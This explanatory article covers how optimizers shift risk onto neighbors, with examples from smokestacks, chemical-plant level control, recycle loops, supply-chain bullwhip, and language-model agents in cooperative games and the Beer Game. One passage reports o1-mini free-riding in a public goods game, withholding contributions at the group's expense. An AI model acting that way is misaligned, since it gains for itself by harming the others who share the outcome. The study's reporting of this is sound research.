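# Optimizers that improve their own unit by shifting risk onto neighboring systems

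## What shifting risk onto a neighbor means

In the early 1970s many US power plants met new air-quality limits by building taller smokestacks. Regulators measured compliance at ground level nearby, and a tall stack lowers those readings without reducing total emissions, because it releases sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides into faster winds that carry them to communities downwind. The number of stacks above 500 feet rose from 2 in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985, according to *Air Quality* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

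Risk shifting means improving the measured performance of one part of a system by making harm to another part more likely or more severe. Process controllers, firms, and AI agents can all do this. To anyone who watches only the part that improved, it looks the same as a real reduction in risk.

### Terms

A *unit* is the part of a larger system that one optimizer controls and is responsible for, here a power plant. The optimizer is whatever chooses the unit's actions, such as a manager, a control algorithm or AI software. A *neighbor* is any system or person whose condition depends on what the unit does, such as a town downwind. The *local objective* measures only the unit's performance. The *system objective* combines the costs of all the units, usually by adding them.

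A *coupling* is the link through which one unit's actions affect another. In the smokestack case, the coupling is wind. Elsewhere it may be a pipe, a database that two programs edit, or the stream of orders in a supply chain, where small swings in demand at the shop can become large ones at the factory (the bullwhip effect). A shared resource couples parties that never deal with each other, as when data centers on one power grid all disconnect at once to protect their own equipment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across organizations, gives the example of energy-trading agents that draw on the same reservoir. Each draw is rational for the agent making it, but together the draws can deplete the reservoir for everyone.

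Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on parties outside the decision an *externality*. Alfred Marshall developed the idea in the 1890s, and Arthur Pigou popularized it in the 1920s. Pollution is the standard example. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, apply the idea to optimization as computer scientists practice it. They divide the people affected into internal stakeholders, who set the objective and the constraints, and external stakeholders, who live with the outcome but whose goals are not included in the objective.

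Even a company's own employees can be external in this sense. In the main illustration from Nokhiz and colleagues, a company assigns employees to time slots at the water cooler to minimize waiting. The schedule shortens the wait but also keeps colleagues from running into each other, so they lose trust and exchange fewer ideas, and service to customers may eventually suffer. Less chat also gives employees more privacy, which is an unplanned benefit. Nokhiz and colleagues propose adding a term for each pair of employees, with a penalty if the schedule separates them and a benefit if it lets them meet, and then solving the problem again.

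A *side effect* is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its reward depends only on the box. Side effects and externalities overlap but are not the same. A side effect that everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented, and Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a stand-in for what matters, harm to other people's interests. An externality can also come from the task itself. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) points out that a face-recognition system for surveillance may work equally well on every skin color and still deprive the whole population of privacy.

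### Reduced, moved, amplified or better placed

When a unit's own risk falls, the total risk may have fallen too, or some of it may have moved elsewhere. A scrubber reduces the total by removing sulfur dioxide before the gas reaches the stack. GAO found that 56 percent of the boilers that fed tall stacks had no scrubber.

Risk shifted onto a neighbor may stay about the same size or grow. *Redistributing Risk* (Whipple, 1985) reports an analysis of nine systems for controlling radioactive effluents at French nuclear plants. Eight of them exposed the workers who installed or monitored the equipment to more radiation than they spared the public, and in two cases the workers' dose was 400 times as large as the dose the public avoided.

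The risk may also have moved to someone better able to bear it. A household that insures its home against fire passes the loss to a company that can spread it over thousands of houses, and both sides are content with the deal. Such transfers are good design, and much of engineering consists of them. The French case is harder to classify. Whipple sees nothing inherently wrong with that kind of transfer, because workers and the public differ in what they know about their risk, how they consent to it and how they are compensated for it. This is a fair point about who should carry a dose, but it is less convincing as a defense of multiplying the dose by 400.

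The same three questions will sort the cases throughout:

- Did the unit's local measure improve?
- Did the neighbor's risk rise?
- Did the total rise or fall?

Risk shifting requires both a gain in the unit's local measure and a rise in a neighbor's risk. If the measure improves and no neighbor's risk rises, the improvement is real. If a neighbor's risk rises and the unit gains nothing, the optimizer has made an error that it has its own reasons to fix. When both conditions hold, whether the transfer is useful or wasteful depends on how total risk across the unit and its neighbors changes.

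Passenger-side airbags reduced total deaths by a wide margin but shifted risk onto children. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites US government figures from 1997 showing that the airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The smokestacks clearly improved the local measure and very probably raised the risk downwind, though the experts whom GAO interviewed could not isolate the contribution of height from that of weather, temperature and total emissions. Whether total harm rose is an open question, because a tall stack spreads the same emissions over a wider area but also gives them more time in the air to form ozone and fine particles.

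Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996) describes a related scheme by the regulation scholars John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, who studied the new risks that safety measures create. They call a new risk to a different population a risk transfer if the hazard is of the same type as the original, and a risk transformation if it is of another type. These are the two categories that involve a neighbor, since Graham and Wiener have separate names for new risks to the people the measure was meant to protect. Esty notes that a risk shifted onto a "forgotten group" becomes an externality like any other.

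### Intent is not required

None of the three questions is about intent. Wiener's evidence comes from medicine, where treatment injures some patients. A Harvard study of more than 30,000 New York hospital records found such injuries in 3.7 percent of hospitalizations, and 72 percent of those injuries involved no error by a physician. Wiener puts most of the blame on fragmentation. For example, one specialist prescribes a drug without knowing about an allergy that another specialist has on file, even though each has done their own job properly. Wiener argues that government agencies are fragmented in much the same way, since each has a mandate for one hazard and little reason to track how its rules affect the others. A single capable decision-maker who bore all the consequences could presumably weigh them.

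Good intentions do not supply the missing information either. Kulynych and colleagues consider a service provider that sincerely wants to benefit society. It chooses its system's settings, $\theta$, with an eye to two things: its own utility and $\hat{B}$, its model of the social benefit. It considers only settings where neither can improve without loss to the other, and among those it takes the one with the highest $\hat{B}$. Call this choice $\theta^*$, and call $\theta^\circ$ the choice it would have made had it known the true social benefit, $B$. The externality is the difference

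$$\Delta B = B(\theta^*) - B(\theta^\circ),$$

which is negative when society ends up worse off than it could have been. If the model is right, the difference is zero. If the model is slightly wrong, then for a class of well-behaved utility functions the shortfall grows roughly with the square of the error. The error is likely to be largest for people whom the provider never deals with. A home-rental platform can treat its guests fairly and still drive up rents for the people who live next door.

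Nokhiz and colleagues offer three causes for these externalities: ignorance, as at the water cooler; error, as when a hiring tool learns from biased records; and the "immediacy of interests", as when a sales campaign lifts this quarter's figures but leads customers to wait for the next discount. They concede that one case can have more than one cause and that finding every stakeholder remains difficult. Their examples are constructed, so they show how to describe an externality but not how common externalities are. The three causes also don't cover a power company that knows where its smoke goes and saves money by sending it there. The company is neither ignorant nor mistaken, and its interest isn't short-term, since the savings may last for decades. By contrast, a firm whose hiring tool turns away its best applicants because of bad data harms them and gains nothing, so better data would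 help both sides.

### A worked example

Suppose that a unit chooses a number $u$ between 0 and 1, say how far to open a valve that sends its waste heat into the plant next door. Its own cost is $(1-u)^2$, so it would like the valve fully open. The neighbor's cost is $2u^2$, and the neighbor has no say. Four settings are worth comparing:

| Setting $u$ | Unit's cost | Neighbor's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
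| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Optimizing the unit alone gives $u = 1$, where the unit's cost is 0 and the neighbor's is 2. The best setting for the pair minimizes their total cost, $(1-u)^2 + 2u^2$. Its derivative, $-2(1-u) + 4u$, is zero at $u = 1/3$, where the costs are 4/9 and 2/9. At that point, opening the valve slightly further would lower the unit's cost by as much as it raised the neighbor's. Moving from there to $u = 1$ lowers the unit's cost by 0.44 and raises the neighbor's by 1.78, four times as much.

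The table also shows that some shifting is worthwhile. Compared with a closed valve, $u = 1/3$ raises the neighbor's cost but lowers the total by a third. At $u = 2/3$, the unit's own cost is 89 percent lower than with the valve closed, but the total is the same because that cost has moved to the neighbor. Beyond that point, the shifting raises the total above its closed-valve level.

The verdict on $u = 2/3$ therefore depends on the baseline. That setting is neutral compared with a closed valve but 0.33 worse than the best joint setting, a baseline closer in spirit to the definition that Kulynych and colleagues use. Penalizing an AI agent's impact requires the same choice of baseline. The arithmetic also assumes that the two losses can be measured on a common scale and that adding them is fair. People may dispute both assumptions when the neighbors are real.

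### Why a better optimizer does not cure this

A more capable optimizer makes fewer mistakes, so it wastes less and stops doing things that hurt the neighbor and help nobody. But the unit in the example makes no mistake, because $u = 1$ is the correct answer to the problem it has. Amodei and colleagues make the general point that wrong objectives lead to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

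A more skilled optimizer can make things worse. If the unit starts with the valve closed and better searching brings it closer to its own optimum, the total falls until $u = 1/3$ and then rises. A mediocre optimizer that gets stuck at $u = 1/2$ leaves a total of 0.75, while a flawless one reaches $u = 1$ and leaves 2. The tradeoff is worst at the end, where moving from 0.9 to 1 lowers the unit's share of the total by 0.01 and raises the neighbor's by 0.38. If the objective omits the neighbor, the optimizer has no reason to forgo even that small gain.

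Experiments with language models suggest something similar. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven AI agents play a public goods game. In each round every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. With all seven in one pool, an agent that keeps a token back gains 0.77, and the others lose 1.37 between them. The agents could also join a version of the game with rewards and punishments. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, contributed a quarter of its tokens or less 69 percent of the time. Four ordinary models never did. The reasoning did little to help the group, since o1-mini earned about 40 tokens a round against 48 for GPT-4o. However, another reasoning model, o3-mini, never free-rode at its medium setting,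 and newer models have since replaced all of these, so I would not generalize from this result to all reasoning models.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) varied how sophisticated the agents were. Seven small language models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only some of them. When it had room for fewer than about half of the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least, and adding learning or a mix of different models made overload more frequent. In the scarcest setting, the most successful agents won 84 percent of their rounds, while the system overloaded in 92 percent of rounds.

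Two details weaken the comparison. The simplest agents flipped a coin weighted to the resource's capacity, a number that the other agents never received. And in an overloaded round the points went to the agents that had held back, so the winners profited from a failure that others caused, which is not quite the same as shifting risk onto them. When the resource had room for more than about half of the agents, the ranking reversed, and the most sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it. Johnson's advice therefore depends on the ratio of capacity to agents. A city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical, cheap software in all the cars, but with five stations it should pay for diverse models that learn.

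## How steady control of one process unit disturbs the next

A chemical plant is a string of units, such as reactors and distillation columns, each feeding the next. A large plant may have thousands of automatic controllers, which hold temperatures, pressures and liquid levels near their targets. A controller that does this well can still disturb the unit downstream, because it holds one quantity steady by changing another.

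### A tank between two units

In a feedback control loop, a sensor measures a quantity, and a controller compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint, and adjusts something that influences the quantity. For example, a tank may receive liquid from a reactor and supply a distillation column. The reactor determines the inflow, so the tank's level controller can only change the outflow. It opens the outlet valve further when the level is above the setpoint and closes it a little when the level is below.

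Let $v$ be the level's deviation from its setpoint, as a percentage of the tank's height. Let $q_{in}$ and $q_{out}$ be the deviations of the two flows from normal, as percentages of the maximum flow. The level rises when more comes in than goes out:

$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = q_{in} - q_{out}$$

Here $\tau$ is the time that the maximum flow would take to fill the empty tank. The simplest controller changes the outflow in proportion to the deviation, $q_{out} = Kv$, where $K$ is the controller's gain. Engineers write "rate of change of" as multiplication by $s$, a shorthand from the Laplace transform, so the balance becomes $(\tau s + K)v = q_{in}$. The two responses follow:

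$$\frac{v}{q_{in}} = \frac{1}{\tau s + K}, \qquad \frac{q_{out}}{q_{in}} = \frac{K}{\tau s + K}$$

A larger $K$ makes the first fraction smaller, which keeps the level steadier, and brings the second closer to 1, the value at which the outflow matches the inflow.

Suppose $\tau$ is 10 minutes and the inflow jumps by 10 percent and stays there. The level then drifts by $(10/K)(1 - e^{-Kt/\tau})$ percent, and the outflow changes by $K$ times as much. If the inflow instead swings with period $P$, the fraction of the swing that reaches the outflow is $K/\sqrt{K^2 + (2\pi\tau/P)^2}$. The table compares a tight controller with a loose one.

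| | $K = 10$ | $K = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Final drift of the level after the jump | 1% | 10% |
| Initial speed of the change in outflow | 10% a minute | 1% a minute |
| Share of a 10-minute swing that passes on | 85% | 16% |
| Level swing when the inflow swings by 10% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

In both cases the outflow ends up 10 percent higher. A tank affects how quickly a lasting change in flow reaches the column, but cannot stop it. Units in series therefore disturb one another even when nothing else connects them, as Larsson and Skogestad (2000) point out in *Plantwide control*.

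If the local objective is to keep the level near its setpoint, $K = 10$ is clearly better, but it makes the column's feed change ten times as fast after a jump. The tradeoff is poor for the 10-minute swing, because tight control roughly halves the movement of the level but passes more than five times as much of the swing on to the column.

Whether steady level control does any harm depends on what receives the outflow. Chemical Processing's *Be Levelheaded About Surge-Tank Control* (2011) describes a level controller as moving variance from the level to the flow through the valve. If that flow enters a large storage tank, the variation has no consequences, but if it feeds another process unit, changes in flow usually cause major upsets. Waste-treatment tanks and tanks for blending finished products also absorb variation harmlessly, according to Control Global's *Processes with no Steady State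 in PID Time Frame Tips (Conclusion)* (2013).

### Letting the level drift

Plants install surge tanks between units to smooth the flow, but a tank held at a perfectly steady level passes every change in inflow on to the next unit. Gous and De Vaal (2021), in *Integral vs. proportional gap for averaging level control*, write that tight tuning turns a feed drum into a pipe and wastes the money spent on it. Averaging level control instead lets the level drift as far as the alarm limits allow. The smallest safe gain is the largest expected change in inflow divided by the room available in the tank. A half-full tank with alarms at 25 and 75 percent has 25 percent of its height to spare in either direction, so it needs a gain of 2 to absorb a 50 percent surge but only 0.4 for a 10 percent surge.

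Standard tuning rules are designed to hold the level steady, and they can give a gain very different from one that works. For the vessel in the Chemical Processing article, the rules gave a gain of 46, but the vessel worked with a gain of 0.4.

King, in *Practical Process Control Part 8*, gives an example in which averaging control stretches the change in downstream flow from a few seconds to about 30 minutes. However, the level stays away from its setpoint for over an hour, which King expects operators to find hard to accept. Michael Brown, a retired control specialist, describes what tends to happen next in instrumentation.co.za's *Loop signature 29* (2025). Operators complain because they have learned that a controller is working only if the reading is at the setpoint, and a technician retunes the loop to act quickly, which defeats its purpose. Brown says this happens in most of the plants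 he has visited. His remedy is to remove the setpoint, link the level to the valve position with a fixed curve, and give the operator only a level indicator.

The technician shifts risk without intending to. Improving a number that matters to hardly anyone makes the feed to the unit downstream less steady.

Operators have one good reason for concern. Gous and De Vaal note that, with typical averaging settings, the level takes more than six times as long to return to its setpoint as it took to stop drifting. A second upset may therefore arrive while the tank is still nearly full. Frequent alarms also make the method less credible. Some levels need tight control. A knock-out pot, which separates liquid from gas, has little spare volume, and liquid that escapes with the gas can wreck equipment.

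### Returning the level to its setpoint

With the proportional controller above, the level stays off its setpoint for as long as the flow stays changed. Most industrial controllers therefore add integral action, which keeps adjusting the outflow until the deviation is gone. Gupta and Kaistha explain in *A Non-linear PI Averaging Level Controller for Plantwide Systems* that this sends the next unit a bigger surge than the one that entered the tank. After a rise in inflow, the tank holds extra liquid that must leave before the level can return to its setpoint, so the outflow must exceed the inflow for a while.

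The surge can grow from tank to tank, much as order swings grow along a supply chain. Gupta, Srivastava and Kaistha, in *Systematic Tuning of PI Averaging Level Control for Recycle Systems*, simulated five identical tanks, each with a $\tau$ of 10 minutes, after a 50 percent step in feed. They used a common setting that returns a single tank's level as fast as possible without oscillation. With that setting, the first tank's outflow overshot its final change by about 14 percent, and the fifth tank's by 70 percent. Levels in the later tanks also passed their alarm limits. No flow overshot with proportional control alone.

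Both of these papers come from DYCOPS 2025, a conference on process control, and both look for a way to return the tank level to its setpoint while passing less of the disturbance downstream. Gupta and colleagues weaken the integral action until the worst overshoot is acceptable, for example 20 percent. They then choose each gain so that its tank just reaches the alarm limit in the worst case. On a simulated plant that separates methanol, acetonitrile and benzene, the standard deviation of the flow was lower than under proportional control when disturbances were fast (0.346 versus 0.443), but higher when they were slow (1.559 versus 1.359). That is probably a good trade, since fast feed changes are especially disruptive.

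Gupta and Kaistha let the gain vary, so that the controller responds gently when the level is near the middle and firmly when it is close to an alarm limit. They tested it on a simulated plant that makes dimethyl ether from methanol. Total energy use fell from 4,288 kilowatts with proportional control to 3,934, a saving of 8.25 percent, because steadier flows allow the plant to run closer to its purity and temperature limits. Two older designs had already saved 6.5 and 7.0 percent in the same test, so most of the saving comes from the general idea and not from the new algorithm. The controller that saved the most energy also let the level in the recycle drum vary the most, so an engineer who judged the controllers by how well they held that level would have ranked it last.

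### Choosing where the variation goes

Deciding which unit should absorb a disturbance requires looking beyond any single control loop. *Plantwide control* refers to decisions about the control system as a whole: which quantities to control, which to measure, which valves to move and how to link them. One of the most important is where in the plant to set the production rate. Level controllers normally adjust the outflows of tanks downstream of that point and the inflows of tanks upstream of it, so changes in the production rate spread from that point in both directions.

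Downs and Skogestad (2011), in *An industrial and academic perspective on plantwide control*, recommend asking where each disturbance goes. They describe a rule that Eastman Chemical has applied in many designs: send disturbances to places that are insensitive to them. Their example is a vessel in which a solvent draws acid out of water. The feed is 30 percent acid, give or take 1 percentage point, and the acid content of the product should vary by no more than 0.33 points. A controller must also hold the boundary between the solvent layer and the water layer. Downs and Skogestad compare several ways to do this:

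- If the controller adjusts the feed and the outgoing water flow stays fixed, the product varies by 0.856 points.
- If it adjusts the outgoing water and the feed stays fixed, the product varies by 0.506 points.
- If it adjusts both and keeps the difference between them constant, the product does not vary at all once the flows settle.

Under the last scheme, 1 point more acid in the feed lowers both the feed and the outgoing water by about 3 units per 100 units of feed. Like insuring a house, this is a useful transfer, because it moves the disturbance to a wastewater stream and to a feed that can presumably tolerate a 3 percent change.

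A buffer can also protect upstream units. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) describes a vessel that separates the gas and liquid arriving from a well. A compressor draws off gas to hold the pressure at 70 bar. If the compressor reaches full speed, the pressure climbs, and at 71 bar a second controller cuts the flow from the well. Between the two setpoints, neither controller acts on the pressure. Widening that gap uses more of the vessel's capacity and postpones the cut in production, which is especially helpful if the compressor's limit is temporary.

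### The snowball effect

Many reactors convert only part of their raw material. The plant separates the rest from the product and sends it back, so the reactor and the separator feed each other. In such loops, a small rise in fresh feed can cause a very large rise in the recycle flow. The chemical engineer William Luyben named this problem the *snowball effect* in the early 1990s.

Wu and Yu, in *Reactor/Separator Processes with Recycle*, analyze a plant that turns a material A into a product B. A distillation column sends B out and returns A to the reactor. In steady operation, the reactor must convert A as fast as it arrives in the feed, apart from a trace that leaves with the product. The conversion rate is $kVz$, where $k$ depends on temperature, $V$ is the amount of material in the reactor and $z$ is the fraction of A in it. If one controller holds the temperature constant and another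 holds the level constant, $k$ and $V$ are fixed, so 10 percent more feed requires a $z$ that is 10 percent higher.

The column then receives a mixture with more A in it and must send more back. If $F_0$ is the fresh feed, and $x_B$ and $x_D$ are the fractions of A in the product and in the recycle stream, the recycle flow is

$$D = F_0\,\frac{z - x_B}{x_D - z}$$

As $z$ rises, the top of the fraction grows and the bottom shrinks. In Wu and Yu's plant $x_B$ is about 0.01, $x_D$ is 0.95 and the normal feed is 460 pound-moles an hour, which gives:

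| Rise in feed | $z$ | Recycle flow | Rise in recycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 500 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 682 | 36% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 930 | 86% |
| 30% | 0.65 | 1,275 | 155% |

At 90 percent more feed, $z$ would have to equal $x_D$, and no recycle flow would be large enough. In Wu and Yu's simulations, changing the feed by 10 percent in either direction moved the recycle by about 30 percent. With 30 percent more feed, the recycle valve reached its limit of twice the normal flow, and the product no longer met its purity specification. The reactor's controllers had kept its level and temperature on target, and the column had to do the extra work.

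Luyben's solution was to fix one flow in the loop. When Wu and Yu fixed the reactor's outflow and let its level vary, the recycle no longer surged. However, a 10 percent change in feed now moved the reactor level by about 20 percent, and 30 percent more feed filled the reactor to 90 percent. Fixing the recycle flow while holding the reactor level constant was worse. That plant could accept only 3 percent more feed, because any more would have required a recycle stream more than 100 percent pure. Wu and Yu prefer a scheme in which the reactor level rises in proportion to the feed, so both units share the extra work. This scheme handled the 30 percent increase without trouble.

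In the conference paper *Plantwide control*, Skogestad considers this comparison misleading, because the conventional scheme kept the reactor half full while its rivals could fill it. The formula supports the objection. With twice as much material in the reactor, $z$ falls to 0.25 and the recycle to about 157. Even with 30 percent more feed, the recycle is only about 301, below the 500 at which the half-full reactor started. Skogestad concludes that the snowball effect is a design problem, because a large enough reactor prevents it and no control scheme can cure it in a reactor that is too small. That seems right for this plant, although the owner must pay for the larger reactor.

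Downs and Skogestad report a similar runaway at a real Eastman plant that made esters. One column washed leftover alcohol out of the product, and another recovered the alcohol and recycled it. Above a certain production rate, each increase in the recycle flow caused a further increase. Over 12 to 24 hours the buildup flooded the columns, and the plant lost several hours of production. The safe rate also changed from day to day, so operators ran the plant more slowly than necessary.

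Eastman solved the problem by fixing a flow inside the loop, the feed to the washing column. If operators now set that flow too high, recycled alcohol makes up part of it and the column draws less from the front of the plant. Production falls, but nothing floods. Skogestad sees little basis for a general rule of fixing a flow in the loop, and the two plants are consistent with that view. When one flow is fixed, something else has to adjust. At Eastman that was the intake of raw material, which could safely fall. In the scheme that tolerated only 3 percent more feed, only the purity of the recycle stream was free to adjust, and it could barely change.

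### Smaller tanks and shared heat

Large surge tanks between units used to keep these interactions small. Wu and Yu give two reasons for doing without them: the tanks are expensive, and large stocks of hazardous chemicals may be environmentally unacceptable. Storing less of a toxic liquid reduces one risk but also removes the buffer between units. In the tank equations, the share of a swing that passes on depends only on the ratio of $\tau$ to $K$. A tank one-tenth the size with a gain of 1 therefore passes on 85 percent of a 10-minute swing, exactly as much as the full-sized tank with a gain of 10. Tuning cannot make up for the lost volume, because the smaller tank is too small to allow a lower gain.

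Heat integration also couples units. Plants save fuel by using a hot stream from one unit to warm the feed of another, so a temperature change in the first unit reaches the second even if no material flows between them. Downs and Skogestad report that Eastman traditionally designed its controls one unit at a time, which worked in plants with plenty of stored material and little recycling. Larsson and Skogestad warn that as recycling and heat integration increase and stored material decreases, this method can produce too many conflicts between units to be practical.

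## How ordering decisions pass instability along a supply chain

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that families used Pampers diapers at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to P&G fluctuated even more. They called this increasing fluctuation the *bullwhip effect*, as Chen, Drezner and colleagues recount in *The Bullwhip Effect*.

Orders link the firms in a supply chain much as flows link the tanks in a chemical plant, and in both a disturbance can grow at every step. A manufacturer that receives erratic orders must hold more stock or keep more capacity than the retailer to provide the same level of service. It also can't tell whether to plan its labor and transport for the average order or the largest one.

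### Why a sensible order misleads the supplier

Suppose a shop sells about 100 cases of beer a week and waits two weeks for deliveries. It follows an *order-up-to* rule, which means that each week it sets a target for the stock it has on hand and on order, then orders enough to reach that target. The target is two weeks of expected sales, where expected weekly sales are the average of the past five weeks.

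Suppose a shop usually sells 100 cases a week and aims to stock twice its average weekly sales over the past five weeks. One week it sells 110 cases. The average rises to 102 and the target rises from 200 to 204, so the shop orders 114 cases, 110 to replace what it sold and 4 to reach the new target. Orders then return to 100. Five weeks after the busy week, that week drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the shop orders 96.

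The wholesaler sees only the orders, so it treats all 114 cases as demand. If it follows the same rule, it orders about 120. The distributor then orders 127, and the factory brews 138. An increase of ten cases at the shop has become an increase of 38 at the factory, even though no one made an arithmetic error.

Updating the forecast causes the growth, and longer delivery times magnify it. If deliveries took four weeks, the same busy week would raise the shop's target by 8 cases instead of 4. A shop that never changed its target would order exactly what it sold and pass on no distortion, but it would run short whenever demand really grew. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend smoothing forecasts rather than abandoning them.

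Other habits add to the swings. A shop that orders in batches sends its supplier one large order, then nothing for weeks. Caplin proved in 1985 that when a shop reorders a fixed quantity whenever stock runs low, the variance of its orders grows in proportion to that quantity. Shops also stockpile during temporary discounts and then stop buying. When they expect a shortage, they order more than they need, hoping for a larger share of whatever the supplier has.

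### How much the swings grow

The standard formula comes from a paper published in 2000, *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues. Let $L$ be the lead time, which is the delivery delay in weeks. Let $p$ be the number of weeks in the average and $D_t$ the sales in week $t$. When the average changes, the target changes by $L$ times as much, so the shop's order is

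$$q_t = D_{t-1} + \frac{L}{p}\left(D_{t-1} - D_{t-p-1}\right)$$

If each week's sales are independent of every other week's, the variance of the orders relative to the variance of sales is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} = \left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 = 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

With $L = 2$ and $p = 5$, the ratio is 2.12. If the shop also adjusts its safety stock to recent forecast errors, the formula becomes a lower bound.

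For a longer chain in which each firm sees only its customer's orders, Chen and colleagues multiply the ratios. This again gives a lower bound, because orders are not independent from week to week. Each surge leads to a dip five weeks later, and the next firm's rule amplifies the two together. The second column below comes from applying the rule repeatedly to independent sales. The last column gives the results if the retailer shares its sales figures and every firm forecasts from them.

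| Variance of orders relative to sales | Lower bound | Full calculation | Sales data shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wholesaler | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Distributor | 9.5 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 37.7 | 9.3 |

Sharing the data reduces the factory's variance by about three-quarters but does not eliminate the bullwhip effect. When the shared forecast rises, every firm still has to raise its own target, so the lead times add up along the chain.

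The retailer's choice of forecast also affects its supplier. Chen and colleagues compare exponential smoothing, a common method that gives recent sales more weight, with a simple average whose errors are equally large. For the shop above, switching from the average to smoothing raises the variance ratio from 2.12 to 2.87. Because the two forecasts are equally accurate, the retailer has no reason of its own to choose the average, which would give the supplier steadier orders. The retailer's orders become even more erratic if it looks for a trend in sales that have none.

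The formula makes strong assumptions. It treats lead times as fixed, assumes that every firm uses the same rule, and lets firms return excess stock for free, although simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that free returns make little difference. The amplification is smaller if high sales in one week tend to continue into the next. With a correlation of 0.9, the ratio falls from 2.12 to 1.46. *The bullwhip effect* (2004), a simulation study by Chatfield, Kim and colleagues, found that irregular deliveries increase the amplification.

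Real chains may also behave very differently from simulated ones. In *Deepbullwhip* (2026), a simulated four-stage semiconductor chain amplified variance 427-fold, and the severity of the effect differed by a factor of 155 between synthetic and real data. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing ordering rules than for predicting swings in a particular industry.

### The Beer Game

The Beer Game lets people experience the bullwhip effect. In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues trace the game to Jay Forrester of MIT, who was trying to explain puzzling swings in production at General Electric. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide only how much to order. They pay for beer in stock and for orders they cannot fill. They cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.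 In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that.

That one step is usually enough to cause large swings. In an influential 1989 analysis of how people play, John Sterman emphasized their misperception of feedback. Players often give too little weight to beer that they have ordered but not yet received. A player who is short of beer orders more, sees no delivery the following week and orders more again, and eventually all of it arrives.

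Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue found in 2006 that the swings persist without the usual operational causes. They also let some teams see inventories along the chain, which reduced the bullwhip effect but did not end it, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

### Language models in all four roles

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had AI agents run all four firms. The agents were copies of one language model, and each saw only its own firm's stock, unfilled orders, incoming order and recent deliveries. The table shows average total costs in 20-week games. The budget cap limited how much each agent could spend.

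| Model | Unaided | Sees customer demand | Budget cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

Student teams at Georgia Tech averaged a cost of 3,207 in the same game, so the best setup's cost was 80 percent lower. Long and colleagues call the winning model Qwen-3 4B but list it as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in their detailed results. Either model is small enough to run on a laptop.

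The human average is misleading, however, because a few teams lost control of their orders and ran up costs of 6,000 to 9,000, while the median team paid 1,735. Seven of the 11 teams did better than GPT-5 mini's average of 2,142, but only one beat Qwen's unaided average. (Long and colleagues excluded a twelfth team, whose costs reached 208,920.) The newer models avoided the very high costs of the worst human teams, but without help, only Qwen clearly outperformed a typical team.

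#### Agent bullwhip

An average can also hide an unreliable agent. Long and colleagues played a 25-week version of the game 30 times with each model, keeping customer demand and instructions the same. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 4,026, with a worst game of 8,912. Qwen was steadier, averaging 1,585 with a worst game of 2,847.

Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences between runs *agent bullwhip*. Let $q_{k,t}^{(r)}$ be the order that firm $k$ places in week $t$ of run $r$. They calculate the variance across runs,

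$$\sigma_{k,t}^2 = \mathrm{Var}_r\left(q_{k,t}^{(r)}\right)$$

Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance increases from one firm to the next upstream, or from one week to the next within a firm. The variance is measured for the same week across games that should have gone identically, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect refers to swings over time within a single run.

With Qwen, retailers' orders barely differed from run to run, but distributors' and factories' orders differed widely, and the spread increased as the game went on. Small differences in early orders changed the stock, unfilled orders and shipments that the agents faced later. The same pattern appeared when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changing demand was not the cause.

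A simplified model explains why small inconsistencies matter. Suppose that each agent's stock target includes a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the error raises this week's target by one case, the agent orders one case too many now and one too few next week. The variance of its orders from this source alone is therefore $2\sigma^2$. Each firm adds its own errors and passes on those it receives. If $\Gamma$ is the amplification at each stage, the factory's variance is at least

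$$2\sigma^2\left(1 + \Gamma + \Gamma^2 + \Gamma^3\right)$$

This is four times the retailer's variance even with almost no amplification, and about 36 times with the smoothing forecast described earlier, where $\Gamma$ is 2.87.

#### Voting, data and spending limits

One common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers for each order, but neither made the runs noticeably more alike.

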